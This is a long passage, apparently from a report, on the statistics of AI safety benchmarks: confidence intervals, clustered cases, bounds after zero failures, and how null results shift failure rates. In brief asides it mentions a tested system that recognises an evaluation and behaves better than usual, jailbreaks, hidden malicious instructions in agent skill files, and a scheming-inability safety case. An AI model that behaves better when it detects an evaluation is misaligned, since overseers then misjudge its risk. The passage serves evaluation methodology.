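The ends of the interval are the values at which the two sides are equal. Since 1.96² is 3.84, multiplying out gives a quadratic equation:

(N + 3.84)t² − (2Nr + 3.84)t + Nr² = 0.

For 37 failures in 370 cases, the equation is 373.84t² − 77.84t + 3.7 = 0, with solutions of 7.3% and 13.5%. For two failures in 50 cases, it is 53.84t² − 7.84t + 0.08 = 0, with solutions of 1.1% and 13.5%. The interval between the two solutions is no longer symmetrical about the observed rate, and it cannot go below zero.

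The *Clopper-Pearson interval*, often called exact, uses binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its lower end is the true failure rate that would give a 2.5% chance of at least as many failures as the test found, and its upper end is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of at most that many. For two failures in 50 cases, the upper end is 13.7%, because a true rate of 13.7% would produce two or fewer failures only 2.5% of the time.

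| Result | Observed rate | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 of 370 | 10.0% | 6.9% to 13.1% | 7.3% to 13.5% | 7.1% to 13.5% |
| 2 of 50 | 4.0% | −1.4% to 9.4% | 1.1% to 13.5% | 0.5% to 13.7% |

The choice of method hardly matters with 37 failures, but with two, a tester could claim a rate below 10% using the normal interval and not using the other two. All three are population intervals, so they include the variation between cases and are usually wider than necessary for estimating the benchmark rate.

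An interval's *coverage* is the share of repetitions in which it contains the true rate. The normal interval's coverage can be much lower than intended. If the true rate is 4% and testers run 50 cases, adding up the binomial probabilities gives a coverage of 87% for the normal interval, 95% for Wilson and 99% for Clopper-Pearson. Most of the normal interval's misses come from the 13% of repetitions with no failures, when its width is zero.

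Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, used simulations to measure how often different confidence intervals contain the true accuracy rate. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 tests for each rate at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. On the smaller tests, the normal interval and the bootstrap interval, which comes from repeatedly resampling the observed results, contained the true rate much less often than they should have. Wilson intervals contained it close to as often as they should have, even on the smallest tests. Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

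A simple Bayesian interval also did well. It starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely and then updates on the results. For two failures in 50 it gives about 1.2% to 13.5%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. When the true rates clustered in one region, contrary to the starting assumption, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests, but this problem soon faded as the number of questions grew.

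Bowyer and colleagues conclude that evaluators should not use the normal interval with fewer than a few hundred questions, but accept that it works for benchmarks with thousands. For safety benchmarks, the number of failures is a better guide to whether the interval works than the number of cases, because the bell curve fits badly when few failures are expected. In a list of 1,000 cases with a failure rate of 0.2%, the expected number of failures is two, the same as in a list of 50 with a rate of 4%.

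### Several variants of one scenario

Designers often make many cases from a few scenarios by changing names, wording or language. If a model falls for one variant of a scam, it will probably fall for the others, so testing a second variant adds less information than testing a new scenario.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 scenarios with four variants each, and the outcomes of any two variants of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5. For V variants with correlation ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (V − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent cases, because each variant contributes its own variance plus a fraction ρ of that variance for each of the V − 1 others. This multiplier, called the *design effect*, is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 here. The 400 cases therefore measure the population rate as precisely as 400/2.5 = 160 independent cases would. With a failure rate of 10%, the 95% margin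 is 4.6 points instead of 2.9. If the correlation were 1, the 400 cases would be equivalent to only 100 independent ones, one for each scenario.

HarnessSafe has a similar structure, with 328 cases expanded from 79 hand-made designs. If each design had the same number of cases and the correlation within designs were also 0.5, the 328 cases would measure the failure rate about as precisely as 127 independent cases.

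Repeated runs of the same case also form clusters. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the median correlation between runs of one problem was 0.744. With five runs, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.744 = 3.98, so the pooled interval should be √3.98 = 1.99 times too narrow for new problems, close to the measured factor of 2.05.

When clusters differ in size, testers can calculate a *clustered standard error* directly from the results. Using Miller's formula, they take every pair of different questions in the same cluster and multiply the two scores' deviations from the average score. The product is positive when both scores are above average or both are below. Testers sum the products over all ordered pairs, divide by n², where n is the number of questions, and add the result to the square of the ordinary standard error. The square root of this total is the clustered standard error.

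Miller applied this formula to Anthropic models on three capability benchmarks. For DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which translates 250 mathematics questions into several languages, but only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test, so the size of the correction is hard to guess without the data.

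The clustered formula also needs enough clusters. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with five questions per cluster, clustered normal intervals still had poor coverage if there were few clusters. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every test size they tried, from 10 to 300 questions.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) estimates the correlation between variants of the same task template at about 0.73 for one-attempt scores on a capability test. It also finds that the usual correction can fail when the score is the share of tasks a model solves at least once in 16 attempts. Corrected 95% intervals covered the true score only 85% of the time with 20 templates of five variants each, and 76% with 10 templates of 10 variants each. One likely reason is that the pilot data gave a poor estimate of the correlation. An any-of-K failure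 rate has the same mathematical form, so a tester who reports one on clustered cases should also check the interval's coverage.

Clustering affects only the uncertainty in the estimated population rate. If the runs are independent, the failure rate on the same 400 cases varies between reruns by the same amount whether the cases come from 100 scenarios or 400.

### What an interval leaves out

None of these intervals accounts for errors in the judge's verdicts. Suppose a model fails 10% of cases, and the judge catches every failure but also marks 2% of safe responses as failures. The expected score is then 11.8%. With 400 cases, the margin is about 3.2 points, so the interval would usually still include the true rate. With 40,000 independent cases, the margin would shrink to 0.3 points, and the interval would almost certainly exclude the true rate.

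An interval also applies only to the conditions tested. In HarnessSafe, for example, GPT-5.6-Sol had a much lower failure rate in Codex CLI than in Claude Code, so an interval for one would not apply to the other. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a conference blog post, lists hardware, environmental randomness and the evaluation procedure as further sources of variation. Repeating a test measures the effects of these sources only if they vary between repeats. Zhou and colleagues submitted all five runs of a problem in the same batch job, and they warn that caching or changes on the provider's servers could have made the runs less independent than their formulas assume.

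Statistical precision does not show that the cases measure the right thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticises treating a benchmark score as the capability itself. For a safety benchmark, the equivalent mistake would be to treat a precise failure rate on 400 written prompts as the model's general tendency to cause harm.

### Standard errors and 95% intervals on charts

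Many charts show one standard error on each side of the estimate. In a large sample, that range contains the true value only about 68% of the time. For Model A, it would run from 8.4% to 11.6%, while the 95% normal interval runs from 6.9% to 13.1%. Arawjo (2026) notes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that readers often take either kind of error bar to mean near certainty. Doubling a one-standard-error bar gives roughly a 95% interval, but not when the sample is small or failures are rare. With two failures in 50, doubling gives a range that extends below zero.

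Arawjo found that most of the error bars AI developers published were standard errors, and that many were not clearly labelled to show which kind they were. The only 95% intervals in Arawjo's examples came from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

Anthropic explained the error bars in one set of results only as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems". Read literally, this means resampling each problem's runs while keeping the list of problems fixed, which would measure only the uncertainty about the benchmark rate. Model E's error bar would then have zero width, although its population rate is uncertain by 2.9 points in either direction.

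## What zero observed failures can show

A system that passes all 400 cases on a benchmark has an observed failure rate of 0%. The normal interval then has zero width, which suggests a certainty the data don't support. A system with a true failure rate of one in 500 would pass all 400 cases 45% of the time.

### The rule of three

If each case fails independently with probability t, the probability that all n cases pass is (1 − t)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of t at which this clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

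(1 − t)^n = 0.05, so t = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 400 cases the bound t is 0.746%. When t is small, it is about 3/n for n cases, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − t is close to −t. This approximation gives 0.75% for 400 cases.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, by Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, repeated it for surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication. The paper recommends the rule for more than 30 patients. At 30, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%.

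The bound is one-sided because the lower end is already zero. A two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval has only a 2.5% error allowance at the upper end, which raises the bound for 400 cases to 0.92%. Testers should therefore say which bound they report.

The 0.75% bound also holds for the benchmark rate when the system is more likely to fail some cases than others. For a given average failure probability, zero failures are less likely when the probability varies across cases than when it is the same for every case, so the formula is conservative. This argument assumes that the runs are independent, but not that the cases were drawn at random.

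A best guess of the failure rate differs from an upper bound and depends on the starting assumption. A Bayesian who starts by assuming that all rates from 0% to 100% are equally likely would expect a rate of 0.25% after 400 cases with no failures. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting assumption, gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100% and leads to an expected rate of 0.12%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cites such disagreements as a reason to use any real information available about the rate. It also warns that a deliberately cautious bound can backfire in later calculations.

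One such calculation is adding bounds together. Suppose testers run 400 cases for each of ten kinds of harm, and all 4,000 pass. Each bound is 0.75%, so the ten add up to 7.5%. But if the ten true failure rates added up to more than 0.75%, the chance of all 4,000 cases passing would be less than 5%, so the sum of the bounds is ten times too high. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes this compounding pessimism as one of the rule's two main shortcomings. The other is that the rule applies only to zero counts, which makes it awkward for comparing a system with no failures to one with two.

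### Clean verdicts and missing verdicts

Suppose instead that 370 of the 400 cases passed and the other 30 gave null results. The sampling bound from 370 verdicts is 0.81%. But if those 30 cases were all failures, the failure rate for the full set would be 30/400, or 7.5%, more than nine times the sampling bound.

Three missing verdicts are enough to matter on a list of any length. If all three cases were failures, the failure rate among n cases would be 3/n, which is the upper bound the rule of three gives when no failures are observed. A tester who reports "no failures, so below 0.75%" when 30 cases returned null results is assuming that those cases would have behaved like the others.

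### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a clean result favours one failure rate over another. Call the elevated rate u and the acceptable rate a. In most of Kaur's examples, a is half of u. (Kaur calls a clean result a "null result", which has nothing to do with missing verdicts.)

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable one. For a clean result it is

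((1 − u)/(1 − a))^n.

Multiplying the prior odds that the rate is elevated by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a smaller ratio lowers them. AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the elevated rate u is 0.1% and the acceptable rate a is 0.05%, a clean result on all 520 has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would then lower the probability of the elevated rate from 50% to 44%. If u is 1% and a is 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073 and the probability falls from 50% to 7%.

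A tester can turn the formula round to find the number of cases needed for a chosen ratio T:

n ≥ ln T / ln((1 − u)/(1 − a)), which is approximately −ln T/(u − a).

The table gives Kaur's results when a is half of u. The last row uses a simpler standard, under which a system with failure rate u should have less than a 5% chance of passing every case.

| Standard for a clean result | u = 1% | u = 0.1% | u = 0.01% | u = 0.001% |
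|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds (T = 0.5) | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cuts the odds tenfold (T = 0.1) | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold (T = 0.01) | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| Less than 5% likely at rate u | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

Kaur derives T from how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, release makes sense only when the odds of an elevated rate are at most 1/L. T is therefore 1/L divided by the prior odds. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad and starts from even odds needs T = 0.01.

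If testers can run at most N cases, the same formula gives the lowest elevated rate for which a clean result can meet the standard. When a is half of u, this boundary is approximately −2 ln T/N. For 100,000 cases and T = 0.5, it is 0.0014%, or one failure in about 72,000 cases. If the elevated rate is lower than that, even a clean result on all 100,000 cases would not halve the odds. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, testers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary, because nobody has reliable estimates of those rates.

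The boundary in Kaur's theorem is less absolute than the word "impossibility" suggests. It rises to 0.0046% if we require a tenfold shift instead of a halving, and falls by a factor of ten if we allow a million cases instead of 100,000. It also depends on *a*, falling by half if the alternative to the elevated rate is a system that never fails rather than one that fails half as often.

### One failure compared with a clean result

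Kaur also compares a clean result with exactly one failure. The likelihood ratio for one failure in n cases is (u/a) × ((1 − u)/(1 − a))^(n − 1). The first factor is 2 when a is half of u, because the failure is twice as likely under the elevated rate. The second factor comes from the n − 1 passes, which are more likely under the acceptable rate.

Kaur puts the two results on one scale by measuring evidence in bits, where each bit doubles or halves the odds. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a paper on safety arguments for engineered systems, traces the use of logarithms of likelihood ratios as a "weight of evidence" to the codebreaking work of Alan Turing and I. J. Good in the Second World War. The figures below are for 520 prompts. The row for 0.2% applies Kaur's formulas to a rate that is not in Kaur's table.

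| Elevated rate u | Clean result | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits for the acceptable rate | 2.77 bits for the acceptable rate |
| 0.5% | 1.88 bits for the acceptable rate | 0.88 bits for the acceptable rate |
| 0.2% | 0.75 bits for the acceptable rate | 0.25 bits for the elevated rate |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits for the acceptable rate | 0.63 bits for the elevated rate |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits for the acceptable rate | 0.96 bits for the elevated rate |

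Zero failures provide 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure when u is 1%, but 0.6 times as much when u is 0.1%. The two results provide equal evidence at the *crossing rate*, which is about 0.69/n when a is half of u, or 0.133% for 520 prompts.

The arithmetic is right, but the first comparison is easy to misread as evidence of safety outweighing evidence of danger. Kaur's abstract describes a clean result at the higher rates as "outweighing a single reproduced failure", but at 1% both results are evidence of safety. A system with the elevated rate would fail about five of the 520 prompts and one with the acceptable rate about 2.6, so one failure is fewer than either rate predicts. Kaur acknowledges this later. One failure becomes evidence for the elevated rate only when u is below about 0.267%. So u must be between 0.133% and 0.267% for a failure to count against the system and a clean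 result to outweigh it.

### The audit of eight suites

Kaur then applies these formulas to eight evaluation suites and names five of them. Kaur did not run any models, but took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed failure rates based on published estimates. The table uses the same formulas to complete Kaur's figures for the five named suites.

| Suite | Prompts | 95% upper bound after a clean result | Chance of a clean result at a true rate of 1% | At 0.1% |
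|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | Almost 0% | 12.2% |

If the true failure rate is 1%, a suite needs 299 prompts for the chance of observing zero failures to fall below 5%. Seven of the eight suites have that many. At a true rate of 0.1%, the requirement rises to 2,995 prompts, which none of the suites has. Kaur describes current benchmarks as three orders of magnitude too small for rare harms. For a list as long as AdvBench, that is about right for detecting a tenfold increase to a rate of 0.001%, but for a tenfold increase to 0.01%, the list is too small by a factor of about 90.

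Detecting a difference between two systems' failure rates takes more cases than bounding one system's rate. With failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the chance of finding a statistically significant difference ranged from 14.9% on XSTest to 59.3% on SafetyBench. An 80% chance of finding one would take about 3,679 prompts per system.

The suites also measure different things, as Kaur notes. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that a model should answer, so a failure is an unnecessary refusal. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. A perfect score on either would be weak evidence of how often a system writes harmful instructions.

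Kaur is the paper's only author and works at APIsec Research Labs, a company laboratory. The code is public, Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary, and the main calculations are correct, though there are small mistakes elsewhere. The first version, from July 2026, gave 298 prompts instead of 299 and said that six suites had enough, which the current version corrects to seven. No one seems to have published a reply yet, so the assumed failure rates and the limit of 100,000 cases rest on one person's judgement.

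### Independence, scoring and resemblance to use

Both the rule of three and Kaur's formulas require independent cases. If a list of 400 cases has 100 scenarios with four variants each, and the variants always pass or fail together, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% rather than 0.75%. Kaur recommends a model that includes the correlation between cases, because correlation makes zero observed failures more likely at any given failure rate.

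Repeated runs of one prompt are clearly not independent. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), each model answered each prompt three times, and an average of 14.4% of responses failed. If every response had failed independently at that rate, about 63% of prompt-model pairs would have had no failures. The actual share was 81.7%, and several prompts failed all three times. One model failed much more often than the others, which explains part of this gap, but most of it remains when the calculation uses each model's own failure rate. Three clean responses to one prompt are therefore weaker evidence than one clean response to each of three prompts.

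Counting responses instead of prompts can make the upper bound several times smaller. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports four flagged prompts out of 328, with five responses sampled for each prompt. If none had been flagged, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 0.9% using the prompts and 0.2% using all 1,640 responses. The smaller figure would be justified only if the five responses to each prompt were independent and the prompts all had similar failure rates.

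Kaur's formulas also assume a fixed scoring rule. A stricter judge raises the failure rate and can bring a harm above the boundary without any new cases. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) found that the scores of automated vulnerability scanners varied by up to 33% in either direction depending on which evaluator judged the responses. The definition of failure matters too. Broadwater found that, across 9,000 responses, Google's Gemma produced almost no incoherent text, but 14.14% of its responses lacked the expected refusal, so a test that counted only incoherent text would have recorded almost no failures.

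The cases also have to resemble the situations to which the bound will apply. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is unsurprising, since most users do not ask for harmful instructions, and Kaur points out that the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

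A clean result on direct requests may not show how well a model resists jailbreaks. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), Claude-Haiku-4.5 had a failure rate of 0.00 on direct requests in all six harm categories, and most other leading models also did well. When testers added jailbreaks, failure rates rose steeply for some of those models but stayed negligible for the Claude models.

Harder cases can also provide more evidence per case, which is Kaur's suggested way past the boundary. In one hypothetical example, an expert's red-team campaign, a series of prompts adapted to the system's replies, succeeds against 90% of elevated-risk systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, as much evidence as a clean result on about 4,400 prompts at an elevated rate of 0.1%. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, the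 ratio is only 0.67. (A caption in the paper says that the two kinds of campaign differ by two orders of magnitude, but measured in bits per campaign the difference is about fivefold.)

To estimate the 90%, testers would have to run the campaign on a reference model they know is unsafe. Kaur says that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the results. The estimate would be too high if the system under test recognises the evaluation and behaves better than usual.

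### Three different claims

The statement "no failure was seen" describes the results and requires only an accurate count of cases, verdicts and null results. It can be true of a very unsafe system if the judge misses failures.

The claim that the failure rate is below 0.75% is an inference that depends on the 95% confidence level, the independence of the cases and the accuracy of the judge. To apply it to real use, testers also have to assume that real requests resemble the cases. Even then, the bound may be less reassuring than it seems, because a 0.75% failure rate would mean about 7,500 failures in a million requests. At that rate, an attacker who made 400 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

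No number of clean cases can show that a system is incapable of a particular failure. A system that fails once in a million attempts would pass all 400 cases 99.96% of the time, so a clean result hardly distinguishes it from a system that never fails. One reproduced failure is nearly conclusive evidence that the system can fail this way, if the judge is reliable. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly says that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot provide concrete assurance of safety.

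Developers sometimes argue that a model is unable to do something. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines one such argument, which relies heavily on tests of whether a model can act stealthily and understand its own situation. The reviewers considered likelihood ratios but did not publish numerical estimates in their main text, because they thought the probabilities would be highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. A more precise ratio also would not resolve the main disagreements, which were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use.

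Zero observed failures cannot prove that an agent is unable to send a customer's records to a stranger. That requires other evidence, such as proof that the agent has no network access. Someone also has to check that the restriction works, since such a restriction failed in Anthropic's three break-ins.

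## Cases without a usable result

Model A has 30 null results and model B has 80. The scored-only rate excludes them, and the full-set rate counts them as passes. Which treatment is better depends on what caused the null results, which may be the model, the product built around it, or the tester's equipment.

### Causes of null results

A *provider block* happens when the company that serves the model uses a separate filter to stop a request or response. If the claim is about the deployed system, and the same filter protects real users, the block is a pass because the user receives nothing harmful. If the claim is about the model alone, the block is a missing observation. For example, a company that plans to run an open-weight model on its own servers without the filter needs to know what the model would have answered.

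A request filter acts before the model reads the prompt, so a block reveals nothing about the model. A response filter acts after the model has written something and is designed to catch harmful text, so the runs it blocks are more likely than others to contain a failure by the model.

The test must also use the same filter that users encounter. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini responded to identical prompts sent through the programming interface (API) and the chat websites. On benchmarks of capability, social bias and sycophancy, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and adjusting the API's settings did not reliably close the gap. The researchers could not confirm that both routes used the same model version, and they did not measure blocks. Still, a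 tester who sees a block through the API should not assume that the chat product would block the same request.

A timeout is part of the system's behaviour if the deployed product has the same time limit. If only the tester imposed the limit, the rest of the run is missing. An agent that emailed a customer's records before the timeout has already failed, but one that had done nothing wrong by then might have done so later. A timed-out run can therefore show a failure but not a pass, unless the product would have stopped at the same point. In accuracy tests, a timed-out run can show a pass but not a failure, since the agent may have finished the job before the timeout. On Terminal-Bench, a capability benchmark of command-line tasks, testers grade whatever a timed-out agent leaves behind, and 11.8% of those runs pass, according to *Benchmarks as Software* (2026).

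Empty and unparseable outputs are harder to attribute. A model may ignore the requested format, but the tester's settings can also prevent it from answering. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, all of them capability tests, and found several such settings. SecEval allowed five tokens (word fragments) per answer, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16. Every request failed, and the model scored 0.3% only because letters in the error messages matched correct answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. RedSage-Bench stopped each response at the first line break, which Qwen3.6 reached while it was still reasoning. Correcting this raised the model's score by 85.9 points. In a safety test, the same faults would make a model look harmless.

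A tool crash occurs when the agent's browser, database or sandbox (an isolated computer environment) stops working. The cause is usually a fault in the test equipment, but an agent can crash its own sandbox, for example by filling the disk. If the deployed product uses the same fragile tool, users will see the same crashes.

A missing judge verdict is always a problem with the measurement, because the tested system has already responded. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether safety judges change their verdicts when someone rewords the policy they apply. For one judge, Gemini-3-Flash, parsing failures left only 245 of 300 records usable, despite up to two retries. Weng and colleagues had given this judge more records than most others to offset the loss. Adding records restores the sample size, but the usable records may still differ from the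 lost ones. A tester who has stored the responses can do better by sending those without verdicts to another judge or a person.

| Cause | If the claim concerns the model alone | If the claim concerns the deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| Provider block | Missing | Pass, if users have the same filter and no harm came before the block |
| Timeout | Failure if harm came first, otherwise missing | The same, but a pass if the product has the same limit and no harm came first |
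| Empty or unparseable output | Missing if the settings caused it, otherwise an outcome to judge under the benchmark's rules | An outcome if users would receive the same output |
| Tool crash | Failure if harm came first, otherwise missing | The same, but an outcome to judge if users have the same tool |
| No judge verdict | Missing until someone scores the response | Missing until someone scores the response |

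### Four rules

A tester can exclude null results, count them as passes, count them as failures, or report them as a separate category. Each rule gives different figures for the two models.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Assumption about the null results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 37/370 = 10.0% | 28/320 = 8.75% | They would have failed as often as the scored cases |
| Count as pass | 37/400 = 9.25% | 28/400 = 7.0% | None would have failed |
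| Count as failure | 67/400 = 16.75% | 108/400 = 27.0% | All would have failed |
| Report separately | 9.25% failed, 83.25% passed, 7.5% null | 7.0% failed, 73.0% passed, 20.0% null | None |

Excluding null cases when estimating the failure rate for the full list is equivalent to assuming that they failed at the same rate as the other cases. Dividing A's failures by 370 gives 10.0%, the same rate as counting 3 of its 30 null cases as failures (40/400). For B, the equivalent assumption is that 7 of its 80 null cases were failures.

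A benchmark's definitions can make unresolved cases count as passes. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the text and images of their skill files. Its attack success rate is the number of confirmed attacks divided by all 108 cases, so a case that the judge could not resolve counts as a failed attack. Each such case could lower the reported rate by 0.9 percentage points. Unresolved judgements of whether the agent finished its legitimate task count as failures too, so the convention can make an agent look both safer and less useful than it is.

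Reporting cases without a usable result separately avoids guessing their outcomes, but it doesn't give a single failure rate, so anyone who wants to rank systems or enforce a limit will have to combine the categories. The tester still has to sort the runs correctly. If the software logs a refusal as an empty output, for example, that run is counted in the wrong category.

A tester can use different rules for different causes. For example, they could count provider blocks as passes, rerun cases in which a tool crashed, and send unreadable verdicts to a second judge. But the tester should assign the rules before seeing the results, because choosing among four rules for each of five causes gives them many ways to reach a preferred failure rate.

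### Worst-case bounds

Suppose a list has n cases, of which f are recorded failures and m are null results. If every null case would have passed, the failure rate is f/n. If every null case would have failed, it is (f + m)/n. These are the *worst-case bounds*, and the rate with no verdicts missing must lie between them:

f/n ≤ failure rate ≤ (f + m)/n.

The bounds are 9.25% and 16.75% for A, and 7.0% and 27.0% for B. They differ by m/n, the share of the list that is missing, which is 7.5 points for A and 20 points for B. B has the lower failure rate when missing cases are excluded, but its bounds contain A's entire range.

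The bounds do not show which rate is likely. B's rate would reach 27.0% only if all 80 null cases were failures, although fewer than one in eleven of its scored cases failed. A reader with a particular limit in mind can instead calculate how many null cases would have to be failures for the rate to exceed it. If the limit is 12%, or 48 failures in 400, B would exceed it if at least 21 of its 80 null cases (26%) were failures, and A would exceed it if at least 12 of its 30 (40%) were. Both percentages are well above the failure rates among scored cases, but 26% would not be surprising if a filter had removed B's worst responses.

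Knowing the causes of the null results narrows the bounds. Suppose B's 80 null results consist of 50 provider blocks, 20 unreadable judge replies and 10 timeouts. The tester sends the 20 unjudged responses to a second judge, which finds three failures, bringing the recorded total to 31.

For a claim about the deployed system, the 50 blocks count as passes and only the 10 timeouts are missing, so the failure rate lies in a fairly narrow range, from 31/400 = 7.75% to 41/400 = 10.25%. For a claim about the model alone, the blocks are missing too, and the same logs give a much wider range, from 7.75% to 91/400 = 22.75%.

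### What a confidence interval leaves out

The 95% Wilson interval for B's 28 failures in 320 verdicts runs from 6.1% to 12.4%. It excludes the 80 cases without a verdict, and its upper end is less than half of B's upper bound.

Adding more cases in the same proportions would narrow the interval but not the worst-case bounds. With 40,000 cases, B would have 2,800 failures in 32,000 verdicts. The interval would shrink to about 8.4% to 9.1%, while the worst-case bounds would still be 7.0% and 27.0%.

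A tester can allow for both an unlucky sample and the worst possible missing outcomes by taking the lower end of the interval for f failures in n cases and the upper end of the interval for f + m failures in n cases. This gives 6.8% to 20.7% for A and 4.9% to 31.6% for B. These ranges are deliberately cautious because they allow for both problems at the same time.

The scored-only rate is accurate on average when a failure and a pass are equally likely to go missing. Let θ be the true failure rate, x the share of failures that go missing, and y the share of passes that go missing. In a large test, the scored-only rate is close to

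θ(1 − x) / [θ(1 − x) + (1 − θ)(1 − y)].

When x equals y, this simplifies to θ. When x is larger than y, the scored-only rate is too low.

Suppose 40 of B's 80 null cases would have been failures. The true rate on the list is then 68/400 = 17%, almost twice the scored-only rate of 8.75%. The null cases include 40 of the 68 failures (59%) but only 40 of the 332 passes (12%). A response filter could easily produce this pattern. A time limit could too, if refusals are short and harmful instructions are long, and so could a judge that returns no verdict on the most disturbing answers. A brief network fault would usually affect failures and passes at similar rates.

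The bias can also come from the mix of cases. Suppose half of B's list is about hacking, and all 80 null results fall in that half. B fails 21 of the 120 hacking cases with verdicts (17.5%) and 7 of the other 200 cases (3.5%). If the missing hacking cases resemble the scored ones, the best estimate for the full list is the average of 17.5% and 3.5%, or 10.5%. This correction requires a weaker assumption than exclusion does, because it compares the missing cases only with others on the same subject. It would not correct for a filter that removed the most harmful responses within the hacking half.

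### How much the choice has changed real scores

The most extreme example comes from the cybersecurity audit. In one CTI-Bench task, a model has to identify the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability. The scoring program could parse only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct. The benchmark excluded unparseable answers, so Gemma-4 scored 100.0%. Counting them as wrong lowers the score to 0.2%.

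Those two scores are also the worst-case bounds, so the test showed almost nothing about Gemma-4's accuracy. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompts, settings and answer extraction and ran the model again, it scored 70.9%. The original set-up could not read the 998 answers, and neither excluding nor penalising them would have fixed that.

AthenaBench, another of the eight benchmarks, also excluded unparseable answers from a task that asks models to rate the severity of vulnerabilities. Berriche and colleagues rescored the same outputs, giving each such answer the maximum error. This change alone lowered the scores of nine of the ten models, by a median of 55.9 points and by as much as 85.4. These are accuracy scores from tasks with demanding answer formats, so the drops may differ in size on safety tests. Berriche and colleagues recommend that benchmarks publish their denominator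 rule and their share of invalid responses.

A much smaller share of missing answers can matter when the effect under study is small. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared how safely six models answered when called directly and when run inside scaffolds, software that adds steps around the model. One scaffold, ReAct, lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools.

Gringras handled missing data in two ways borrowed from clinical trials. An *intention-to-treat* analysis keeps every patient in their assigned group, even those who stopped taking the drug, and so estimates the effect of prescribing it. A *per-protocol* analysis includes only the patients who followed the treatment plan. It tries to estimate the effect of taking the drug, but people who stop may differ from people who continue, so the groups may no longer be comparable.

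In Gringras's study, an answer that the software could not parse is the equivalent of a patient who stopped treatment in a clinical trial. On multiple-choice benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro gave unparseable answers 1.0% of the time when called directly and 3.4% of the time through ReAct. ReAct lowered the model's safety rate by 1.6 percentage points under intention-to-treat scoring, which counts unparseable answers as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points under per-protocol scoring, which drops them.

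Suppose, for illustration, that 90.0% of the readable direct answers and 90.6% of the readable ReAct answers are safe. Counting unreadable answers as unsafe lowers these rates to 0.990 × 90.0% = 89.1% for direct calls and 0.966 × 90.6% = 87.5% for ReAct. ReAct goes from 0.6 points above direct calls to 1.6 points below, although its unreadable answers were only 2.4 points more common.

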